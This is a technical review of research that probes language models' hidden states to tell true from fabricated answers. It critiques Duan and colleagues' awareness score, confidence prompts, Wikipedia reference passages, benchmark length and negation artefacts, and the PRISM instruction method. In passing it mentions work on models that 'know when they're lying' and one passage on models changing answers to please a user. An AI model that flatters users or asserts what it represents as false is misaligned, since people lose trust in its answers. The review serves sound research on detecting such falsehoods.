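# How prompts and reference text change the internal signals that separate true from fabricated answers in language models

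## Hidden states, fabricated answers and ways to measure their separation

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word, picking one, appending it and repeating. Its answers to questions are fluent but sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers usually sound as confident as the right ones. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for differences between the two in the numbers the model computes while it reads or writes an answer. On average, those numbers differ between true and false answers. Adding an instruction or an encyclopedia passage to the prompt, the text the model receives, can change that difference. This research requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all of it uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Most of the models studied have between 2 and 80 billion parameters.

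### From text to hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Each of these new vectors is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states in this model.

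Attention moves information between tokens by letting the hidden state at one position draw on the states at others. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains, a position can draw on everything before it but nothing after it, and the model generates its answer from the last position after the final layer. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the hidden state for "Paris" cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because "France" comes later. The state for the closing full stop can, which is why most studies read the hidden state at the last token.

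In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which hidden states affect whether LLaMA-2-13B judges a statement true or false. They gave the model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, ran the model again and stored its hidden states. Finally, they reran the false version, swapping in one stored state at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps changed the output at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the states at the end of the statement probably store its truth value. They preferred the full stop to the last word because states over the last word sometimes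 grouped by the word itself; for example, sentences ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

The separation also depends on the layer. A common method picks the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false classes to variance within them. Poulis and colleagues found that separation peaks at different layers for different tasks. For simple facts about cities, a classifier separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 on, while for arithmetic the separation appeared in much later layers.

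### Fabricated answers, given and self-written

A fabricated answer is a false answer presented as fact, whether the model wrote it or an experimenter supplied it. Many researchers call such an answer "hallucinated", but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reserve "hallucination" for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text. They call a false answer a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one.

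A model can produce a false sentence even when its hidden states afterwards indicate that the sentence is false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give three reasons. First, a model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. Second, probability can be spread over many correct phrasings, so that a single wrong one is more likely than any of them. Third, models often sample the next word at random from their probabilities instead of choosing the most likely one.

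In some experiments, the model reads a statement written by the experimenter, and researchers test whether its hidden states reflect the statement's truth. In others, the model answers a question itself, and researchers check the answer and test whether the hidden states reflect its correctness. Results for one task do not automatically hold for the other. Experimenters can write matched pairs of statements that differ in a single word. When the model writes the answers, the questions it gets wrong tend to be harder or more obscure than those it gets right, so a classifier may detect obscurity instead of error. Azaria and Mitchell tried both tasks. Tested on topics left out of its training data, their classifier labelled given statements with an average accuracy of 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, the best accuracy was 64%.

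### Measures of separation

"Separation" here means how much hidden states differ between true and fabricated answers, and there are several ways to measure it.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It can mislead when applied directly to hidden states. Suppose every true answer produced the state (10, 1) and every fabricated answer produced (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two states would be 0.98, close to the maximum, even though the second coordinate separates the classes without error.

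The distance between class averages avoids this problem. It is the length of the vector θ = μ(true) − μ(false), where μ(true) is the average hidden state for true answers and μ(false) is the average for fabricated ones. The direction of θ is one version of the truth direction, the line in activation space along which true and false separate best. Duan and colleagues use a related quantity, the awareness score, which measures how much more a correct answer moves the final hidden state than a fabricated one.

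A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label such as true or false from hidden states. Most probes use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the hidden state and turns the weighted sum into a probability. These weights also define a truth direction, but it need not match θ. If another feature of the sentences overlaps with truth in activation space, the logistic regression direction tilts away from that feature, which improves classification. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how much this shifted LLaMA-2-13B toward labeling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled them true as confidently as it does true statements. With training data about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe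 classified the test statements about equally well. The angle between truth directions from two experiments is therefore hard to interpret unless both used the same method.

Probe accuracy is the share of cases that a probe labels correctly, and it depends on where one sets the threshold between "true" and "false". AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Azaria and Mitchell tested a probe on sentences that the language model had written itself. The probe called about 70% of them true when slightly under half were, which held its accuracy to 64%, but its AUROC was 0.76. Tuning the threshold on a held-out part of the data raised accuracy to 71%. Laubrock makes the same distinction in psychological terms,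 between a judge's sensitivity and the criterion for saying yes.

Distance and readability can change in opposite directions. For example, suppose the scores of true answers and fabricated answers each follow a bell curve along the same line.

| Distance between averages | Standard deviation of each class | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.76 | 69% |

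The AUROC here is Φ(d / (σ√2)), where d is the distance, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The distance has doubled but the standard deviation has quadrupled, so the classes are harder to tell apart. A prompt that doubled every number in every hidden state would double both the distance and the standard deviation, leaving the AUROC unchanged.

Real hidden states can resemble this toy example. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied three models of about 7 billion parameters on matched pairs of examples and found that a single shift between class averages carries nearly all of the signal. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. The finding covers only matched pairs, in which little besides truth varies.

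Probes can score high for reasons other than truth, and two controls help rule these out. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same probes on it. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes do not create the separation by themselves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while the wording classifier scored 0.49.

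### One truth direction or many

Early studies suggested that a model might have a single truth direction, the same for every subject and form of sentence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for one without telling the probe which answers were true. They completed each yes/no question with "Yes" and then with "No", and searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with a penalty for giving each a probability of one half. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. It also transferred between unrelated tasks, which Burns and colleagues read as a sign that models may hold a task-agnostic representation of truth. Azaria and Mitchell's finding of transfer to unseen topics supported the same idea.

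Marks and Tegmark's results were already more mixed. In their LLaMA-2 models, the lines that separate true from false in different datasets aligned "often, but not always". True and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a common direction in the 70-billion one. Even in the 70-billion model, the agreement was loose. *How High Is 0.6?* rechecked the result and found that a probe trained on "larger" statements scored only 0.55 on "smaller" statements in that model, and 0.07 in the 13-billion one.

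*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a truth direction might exist. In training text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks truth predicts the following words better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a line. This explanation does not require the line to be the same for all kinds of text.

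Negation has been the standard test of whether probes generalize. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, but part of the pattern may come from the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones almost perfectly backwards at layers 4 to 10 (AUROC near 0) and handles them well from the middle layers on. Bao and colleagues read their 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12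 and 13, where that change is happening.

Results are less favourable for answers that models wrote themselves. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The probes transferred among general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of truth directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine very close to 0.

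Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but scored only about 0.55 AUROC when the model changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. On this account, general and specialised directions can coexist, and a probe trained on one subject picks up a blend of them. Azizian and colleagues' results with mixed training are largely compatible with this, because the large drops came when the mixture left out the task under test. With every task included, the probes fell only slightly short of specialised ones. Ying and colleagues also found that plain cosine similarity between directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that gives little weight to dimensions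 along which the hidden states barely vary explained 98%, so a large angle between two truth directions can be partly noise.

The early claim holds in a narrower form: in larger models, at suitable layers, a single direction separates true from false across many simple factual statements. The direction is less reliable for harder statements, and it also changes with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues report that a bare instruction to judge correctness is enough to rotate it. Even when the direction can be read, the model may not use it. Laubrock could decode the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling in every model tested, but the answers of several base models, which had no assistant training, did not reflect it.

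Results can depend heavily on whether a researcher uses a frozen probe, trained once and applied unchanged, or a refitted probe, trained afresh for each condition. In one of Poulis and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on counting over two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe refitted to the longer lists scored 0.82. The hidden states still contained the information, but in a direction that the frozen probe did not read. For every experiment that changes a prompt or adds reference text (a passage meant to bear on the question), we can therefore ask whether the distance between true and fabricated answers grows or shrinks, whether the truth direction turns, and whether a probe reads the difference better or worse than before.

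## Paired answers: confidence prompts and reference text in one experiment

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, ran one of the earliest experiments to vary both the prompt and the reference text. They gave a model the same question twice, followed once by a correct answer and once by a fabricated one, and compared how far each answer moved the model's final hidden state. They then repeated the comparison with prompts that praise or belittle the model's expertise, and with a Wikipedia passage before the question. They concluded that language models are aware of hallucination, that this awareness correlates with the model's uncertainty, and that reference text increases the awareness.

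The experiment used three models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family: the 7B and 13B base models, and LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, which was trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from two public benchmarks. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. HaluEval has 10,000 question-answering items, each with a correct answer, a fabricated answer and a Wikipedia excerpt that helps with the question. Duan and colleagues drew 1,000 of these items at random. The models read these answers but did not write any of them.

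### Three hidden states and one score

One TruthfulQA question asks what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. The fabricated answer is that you grow watermelons in your stomach, and the correct one is that nothing happens. The model processes the question with each answer in a separate run, and the experimenters keep three hidden states from the last layer:

- s1, at the last token of the question, before any answer
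- s2, at the last token of the fabricated answer
- s3, at the last token of the correct answer

Later text can't affect s1, so s1 is the same in both runs if the text before the question is the same. The awareness score is cos(s1, s2) − cos(s1, s3). It is positive when the correct answer turns the hidden state further from s1 than the fabricated answer does.

The awareness score can miss a large separation between the two answers because it only compares their distances from the question. An example with invented numbers and two dimensions shows how. If s1 = (1, 0), s2 = (0.8, 0.6) and s3 = (0.6, 0.8), all three vectors have length 1. The cosine similarity to s1 is 0.8 for the fabricated answer (s2) and 0.6 for the correct one (s3), so the score is 0.2. If s3 is instead (0.8, −0.6), both answers turn the state by the same angle in opposite directions, and the score is 0. Yet s2 and s3 then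 have a cosine similarity of only 0.28, so a probe could easily tell them apart.

The expected sign of the score is also unclear. Duan and colleagues suggest that s1 already encodes the answer the model anticipates. If so, a correct answer might leave the state closer to s1, which would make the score negative. They count any score significantly different from zero as awareness, but in their comparisons they treat a higher positive score as more awareness.

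On TruthfulQA, without any added prompt, the average score was 0.051 for LLaMA-2 7B, 0.039 for LLaMA-2 13B and 0.035 for the chat model. Interpreting these averages requires knowing how much the score varies between questions, which a standardized effect takes into account by dividing the average by the standard deviation. The paper's tables give t, the average divided by its standard error, so dividing t by the square root of the number of questions gives the standardized effect. For LLaMA-2 7B, this is 10.69 / √817 = 0.37. If the scores are normally distributed, about 65% of the questions have a positive score and 35% a negative one. With 817 questions, an average like that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a poor predictor of the score on any single question.

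Standardizing also changes the comparison between models. Duan and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the 13B and chat models to overconfidence. After standardizing, though, the 13B model has the largest effect of the three, at 0.43, and the chat model has the smallest, at 0.30. On HaluEval, the 13B model scores higher than the 7B model even before standardizing. The larger model therefore appears less aware on only one dataset, and only when the scores are not standardized.

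### Encouraging and discouraging prompts

The experiment uses encouraging prompts, such as "You excel in answering the following question with expertise", and discouraging ones, such as "You have limited expertise in answering the following question". In what the paper calls pro-prompting, the encouraging prompt comes before the question paired with the correct answer, and the discouraging prompt comes before the question paired with the fabricated answer. Anti-prompting swaps the two.

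| Prompts (TruthfulQA, 817 questions) | LLaMA-2 7B: score | Standardized | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B: score | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the correct answer | 0.098 | 0.61 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
| None | 0.051 | 0.37 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| Favour the fabricated answer | 0.012 | 0.08 | −0.014 | −0.11 |

Duan and colleagues infer from this pattern that the score tracks the model's internal confidence in the answers. But the correct and fabricated answers never follow the same prompt, so the score may reflect the prompts rather than the answers.

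The published averages allow a partial check. Let F be the cosine similarity between s1 and the state after the fabricated answer, and C the same for the correct answer. Add (e) for the encouraging prompt and (d) for the discouraging one. Then:

pro-prompting = F(d) − C(e)

anti-prompting = F(e) − C(d)

pro + anti = [F(e) − C(e)] + [F(d) − C(d)]

Each bracket in the last line is an awareness score with the same prompt before both answers, so the comparison is fair. Half the sum is therefore the average score under matched prompts, which is 0.055 for LLaMA-2 7B and 0.037 for the chat model. With no prompt, the scores are 0.051 and 0.035, so matched prompts would have changed the average score little.

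Subtracting the two scores isolates the effect of the prompts:

pro − anti = [F(d) − F(e)] + [C(d) − C(e)]

Each bracket here compares the two prompts before the same answer. Averaged over correct and fabricated answers, the cosine similarity was higher after the discouraging sentence by 0.043 in LLaMA-2 7B and by 0.05 in the chat model, so answers moved the hidden state less after that sentence. This may be an effect of the confidence expressed or of the different wording, and the experiment has no neutral sentence to distinguish the two. The published figures also don't show whether encouragement before both answers would separate correct from fabricated ones better than discouragement before both.

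This arithmetic assumes that each cosine uses the s1 from its own run. Duan and colleagues say in a footnote that they need to extract s1 only once because it is identical in both runs. That is true without prompts, but not when the two runs begin with different sentences. If they reused a single s1 here, one of the two cosines compares states from differently prompted runs, and the score directly includes the difference between the prompts.

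### A Wikipedia passage before the question

The reference-text test is fairer in this respect because the same passage comes before both answers. Duan and colleagues ran each HaluEval question with and without its Wikipedia excerpt.

| Model (HaluEval, 1,000 questions) | Without passage: score | Standardized | With passage: score | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.044 | 0.16 | 0.137 | 0.57 |
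| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.144 | 1.49 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | −0.162 | −0.76 | 0.074 | 0.53 |

In the two base models, the passage widened the gap between correct and fabricated answers. The average gap tripled in the 7B model and rose by about 70% in the 13B model. The 13B model's standard deviation also fell by almost a third, from roughly 0.14 to 0.10, which is why its standardized effect grew so much. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 1.49 corresponds to a positive score on about 93% of questions.

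If awareness means any gap different from zero, as the paper defines it, the passage reduced the chat model's awareness, although the paper singles this model out as the clearest case of improvement. Without the passage, the model scored −0.162, meaning that fabricated answers moved its hidden state much more than correct ones did. The passage reversed the sign and shrank the gap to 0.074, or from 0.76 to 0.53 in standardized terms. The paper marks the −0.162 as not significant only because the test was one-tailed and could detect only scores above zero. With t = −23.94, a two-tailed test would put the probability of such a result by chance at far less than one in a billion. The one-tailed test also misses a smaller negative result among the prompts, where the chat model scored −0.014 (t = −3.08).

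The sign of the score seems more likely to depend on how the two benchmarks word their answers than on whether the model has awareness. With no prompt or passage, the chat model scores 0.035 on TruthfulQA and −0.162 on HaluEval, so counting only positive scores as awareness would mean that it has some awareness on TruthfulQA and the opposite of awareness on HaluEval.

Another problem is that the passages often contain the correct answer. One question asks at which university the author of *A New Kind of Science* designed a computer algebra system, and the passage mentions Caltech. The correct answer then repeats a word from the passage. A hidden state could respond to that repetition, or to agreement between the answer and the passage, without any change in how the model represents truth. Such a signal could still be useful for checking answers against documents, but it isn't evidence that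 the passage helps a model draw on its stored knowledge.

### Artefacts in the answer pairs

Both benchmarks contain cues unrelated to truth. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate correct from fabricated answers with a classifier whose only inputs were six surface features of the answer: two counts of negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and their variety. It reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval, mainly because fabricated answers there are longer, averaging 11.2 words compared with 2.3 for correct ones.

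Two other papers from 2026 confirm this. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports an AUROC of 0.970 from word count alone. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right for 95.9% of HaluEval questions. The paper also notes that people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the fabricated ones, and it excludes HaluEval from its experiments for these reasons.

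Answer length could easily affect the awareness score, because the last layer's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token. The model may predict the rest of a sentence after a two-word name, but a line break after a complete sentence. The two states would then differ even if both answers were true. Length alone can't explain the effect of the Wikipedia passage, because the answers were the same with and without it. Length could contribute only by interacting with the passage, for instance if a passage in full sentences changes what the model predicts after a short name.

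TruthfulQA has the same problem to a lesser degree. Namjoo and colleagues audited a revised version with 790 pairs, in which correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6. The main cue is negation. About 25% of the correct answers open with a word such as "no" or "not", against 6% of the incorrect ones, because the truth about a popular misconception is often a denial. The six features reached an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the negation features. A cue that strong could produce an effect as small as LLaMA-2 7B's 0.37, although nobody has shown that it does.

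Another well-known criticism of TruthfulQA applies less here. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) advises against using HaluEval or the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and shows that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the latter without seeing the question. The reply from the benchmark's creators, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, explains that many reference answers were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker shown all the options could look for the odd one out. This strategy needs several options, but the pairs in the awareness experiment have only two answers, and the model never sees them together.

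The link between length and error also appears when models write their own answers instead of being given a benchmark's ready-made ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct tended to be longer than correct ones. Eigenscore, a detection method that measures how much hidden states vary across several answers to the same question, had a correlation with length of 0.83 for the Llama model and 0.89 for the Mistral one.

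No direct replication of the awareness score seems to exist. The closest later test is *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which compares 22 ways of detecting fabricated answers. One of these trains a probe on the difference, cosine similarity and distance between the hidden states just before and just after the answer. In Llama-3.3-70B it reached an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval and 0.66 on TruthfulQA. A control that compares only the words of the two answers reached 0.98 and 0.69, so the hidden states added almost nothing. Unlike the earlier design, *PARALLAX* puts the correct and the fabricated answer in the same prompt, which makes the wording easier to exploit. The paper's main probe, which compares states across layers, fell from 0.96 on HaluEval to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

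The before-and-after probe did much better on another benchmark, HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.77 for the control. But Namjoo and colleagues point out that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 items come unchanged from HaluEval. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a real signal than it would be if HaluBench were a set of freely written answers, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it. On RAGTruth, where people labelled answers that models had written from source documents, the same probe scored only 0.57.

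### Uncertainty and question difficulty

Duan and colleagues say that awareness corresponds to the model's uncertainty about the answers, but they did not compare the awareness score with a separate measure of uncertainty. They assumed that an encouraging sentence makes the model more certain and a discouraging one makes it less certain. They could have used perplexity or semantic entropy to check whether the prompts changed the model's certainty and whether the awareness score changed with it. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigns to an answer's words, and semantic entropy measures how much meaning varies across several sampled answers to the same question. *The Illusion of Progress* applies both to models of similar size.

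Duan and colleagues also argue that models are more aware of hallucination when they are likely to get a question wrong. TruthfulQA has 437 "adversarial" questions, which came from a procedure aimed at questions that models get wrong, and 380 others. LLaMA-2 7B's average score was 0.057 on the adversarial questions and 0.044 on the rest. They tested whether each average was above zero but report no test of the difference.

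The published tables give enough information to test the difference. Dividing each average by its t gives standard errors of 0.0071 and 0.0063. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.009. The difference of 0.013 then has a t of about 1.4, below the usual threshold of about 2. The same calculation gives 1.4 for the chat model and 1.9 for the 13B model. All three differences are in the same direction, but the models were tested on the same questions, so the results aren't independent. In standardized terms, the 7B model's effects are nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.36.

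Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that much of the apparent success in predicting hallucinations comes from features of the questions, and that controlling for these features leaves a much smaller contribution from the model itself. Pairing avoids this problem when comparing two answers to the same question, but not when comparing two groups of questions. The groups may also differ in how their answers are worded. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the surface cues, they discarded 44% of the adversarial pairs and 35% of the others.

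### Attention blocking and truth directions

To examine where the difference comes from, Duan and colleagues also stopped the last token of each HaluEval answer from attending to the question in layer 20 and above, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. It moved further for correct answers than for fabricated ones in all three models. They infer that producing a correct answer depends on taking information directly from the question, while fabricating one does not. A simpler possible explanation is answer length. The last token of a two-word answer has little besides the question to attend to, while the last token of an eleven-word answer can also attend to the rest of its sentence.

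Duan and colleagues then varied the layer at which the blocking began. The difference between correct and fabricated answers fell as the starting layer moved from 0 to 10, rose from 10 to 20 and fell again after that. This is weak support for their conclusion that the middle layers are best for detecting hallucinations. Blocking from layer 10 up covers everything blocked from layer 20 up, plus layers 10 to 19. The rise therefore means that also blocking layers 10 to 19 made correct and fabricated answers more alike in their response.

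Better evidence for the middle layers comes from probes. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's 83% accuracy on given statements at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 73% at the last layer, the only one that the awareness score uses. *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024) compared cosine similarities between correct and incorrect answers in three 7B models, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and also singled out layers 9 to 16. But when Servedio and colleagues repeated their test on sentences written by OPT-6.7b, the late layers did best.

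Finally, Duan and colleagues looked for directions associated with truth. For every pair, they took the change in hidden state from question to answer. They analyzed the changes for correct and fabricated answers separately, using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. They then listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each line. In the chat model, these included "Correct", "YES" and "Right" for correct answers, and "False" for fabricated ones. The awareness score explained 32% to 36% of the variation in how far the changes extended along these lines. This does not independently support the score, because the score and the changes come from the same three hidden states.

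They also added the correct-answer direction to the chat model's final hidden state while it wrote answers. They show ten examples they chose where the output improved, but give no success rate. In two of the ten, the original answer was already right and adding the direction only shortened it. That would be expected if the direction partly encodes brevity, because correct answers in HaluEval are so short.

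### A cleaner design

A better experiment on prompts would put each prompt before each answer, giving four combinations, and test whether the gap between correct and fabricated answers is larger under encouragement than under discouragement. It would use several wordings of each prompt, and neutral sentences of the same length to measure the effect of adding any sentence.

The paired answers should differ as little as possible except in truth, and should end in the same token. Some suitable material already exists. *FlashAttention with Statistics* keeps 1,108 HaluEval answers, with equal numbers correct and fabricated at every length, which lowers the AUROC for telling them apart by length to 0.500. Namjoo and colleagues provide 476 TruthfulQA pairs on which their six features score only 0.528. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* replaces HaluEval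 with benchmarks that include FACTOR, where every wrong option changes a single fact in a correct text.

A small edit that makes a text false often makes it less probable too. On FACTOR, choosing the option with the highest probability under Llama-3.1-8B beat that paper's hidden-state detector by 5 to 14 percentage points. An experiment should therefore record the probability the model assigns to each answer, and check whether hidden states separate true from false among equally probable answers. It should also use facts the model is likely to have learned. Servedio and colleagues partly did both by dropping true statements that were implausible to the model and choosing false ones that were plausible to it.

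Each question needs three reference passages: one that contains the correct answer, one on the same subject that doesn't, and one that supports the fabricated answer. If the gap reverses with the third, the hidden states reflect the passage rather than the facts. The researchers should also use two-tailed tests and measure the distance between the two answer states directly at several layers, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) later did with and without reference text. To support a claim about uncertainty, they would need to measure semantic entropy or something similar for the same questions under each prompt and passage.

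## Asking the model to judge whether a statement is true

In Duan and colleagues' experiment on confidence prompts, correct and fabricated answers followed different prompts, so the effect of the prompt was hard to separate from the effect of truth. Studies of evaluation instructions avoid this problem by adding the same instruction to every statement, true or false. The instruction asks the model to judge whether the statement is correct. Researchers then compare the model's hidden states with and without the instruction.

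Most of the evidence comes from two probe studies. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called PRISM and found that an instruction makes the truth directions of different topics more similar, so a probe trained on one topic works better on others. In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues found that instructions also turn the truth direction away from the one for statements given without an instruction, and that they do little for statements that require counting.

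### PRISM and the share of variance along the truth direction

Zhang and colleagues tested the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B and 13B on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, general facts and inventions. Their first prompt gives the statement and then asks "Is the above statement correct?" They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer.

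To measure how prominent truth is among everything else that varies between hidden states, they calculate the share of variance that lies along the truth direction. With θ again the difference between the class averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of all the hidden states, the share is:

R = θᵀΣθ / (|θ|² × trace(Σ))

Here θᵀΣθ / |θ|² is the variance along the truth direction, and trace(Σ) is the total variance. If the hidden states differed only along θ, R would be 1. If the variance were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, R would be about 0.0002. In the 7B chat model, the average R over the six topics was 0.0725 for bare statements. With ten instructions that GPT-4o wrote as variations on the first one, the average ranged from 0.0875 to 0.1513.

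A larger share of variance along θ doesn't necessarily make it easier for a probe to separate true statements from false ones. If half the statements are true, the variance along θ is D²/4 + w, where D is the distance between the two class averages and w is the variance within each class along θ. The share can grow because the classes move apart, because each class spreads out along θ, or because the states vary less in other directions. Greater spread within each class can't help a probe, but the other two changes could.

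In Poulis and colleagues' data, the share of variance along a probe's direction is only loosely related to how well the probe separates true from false statements. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction accounted for 3.3% of the variance for statements that count two cities, yet the probe reached an AUROC near 1. For joined statements about two cities, the direction accounted for 29%.

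Zhang and colleagues use the variance share to choose an instruction, and report a correlation of 0.77 between the share and the accuracy of a simple probe. That figure includes the condition without an instruction, which has both the lowest share and the lowest accuracy. Across the ten instructions alone, the correlation calculated from their numbers is about 0.56, which is not statistically significant with ten points (p ≈ 0.09). Choosing the instruction with the highest share, "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", gave an accuracy of 0.752, which ranked third and was about two percentage points above the average of 0.730. The most accurate instruction, "Is there accuracy in the claim '[statement]'?", reached 0.775.

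### Transfer between topics

The instruction also made the truth directions of different topics more similar. The average cosine similarity between two topics' directions rose from 0.46 for bare statements to 0.79 with the first prompt. For cities and inventions, the least similar pair without a prompt, it rose from 0.25 to 0.85. The fact that all the prompts end in the same words can't alone explain this increase, because θ is a difference between averages, so anything the instruction adds equally to every hidden state cancels out.

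To test whether this similarity helps, Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on one topic and tested them on the other five. One projects the hidden state onto θ, and the other is the small neural network from Azaria and Mitchell's study. They added the instruction with the highest variance share to both the training and test statements.

| Model and layer | Probe | Accuracy, bare statement | Accuracy, with instruction |
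|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, last | Simple | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, last | Neural | 0.656 | 0.774 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 16th | Simple | 0.517 | 0.792 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 16th | Neural | 0.577 | 0.794 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat, last | Simple | 0.546 | 0.789 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat, last | Neural | 0.686 | 0.799 |

The instruction was chosen using labels from all six topics, including the test topics. This can't explain the gain, because even the worst of the ten instructions brought the simple probe to 0.693 at the last layer of the 7B model.

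The lack of an instruction may not fully explain the low accuracies. Azaria and Mitchell's network reached 83% on unseen topics with a base model and no instruction, but it was trained on several topics at once. Training on varied topics may help as much as an instruction does. The threshold may also matter. According to Zhang and colleagues, the simple probe labels a statement true if the dot product of its hidden state and θ is positive. If nearly all the dot products are positive, accuracy will be close to 50% however well they rank the statements, and an instruction could raise accuracy just by moving them to either side of zero.

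A test on TruthfulQA avoids the threshold problem because it reports AUROC. Zhang and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B-Chat answer 790 questions and labelled each answer by its similarity to reference answers. They trained the probes on the first 20% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which cover different subjects. With the strictest similarity cutoff, the instruction raised the simple probe's AUROC from 0.528 to 0.711 and the neural probe's from 0.665 to 0.725. The instruction therefore also helps with answers that the model wrote itself, and thresholds alone don't explain the improvement.

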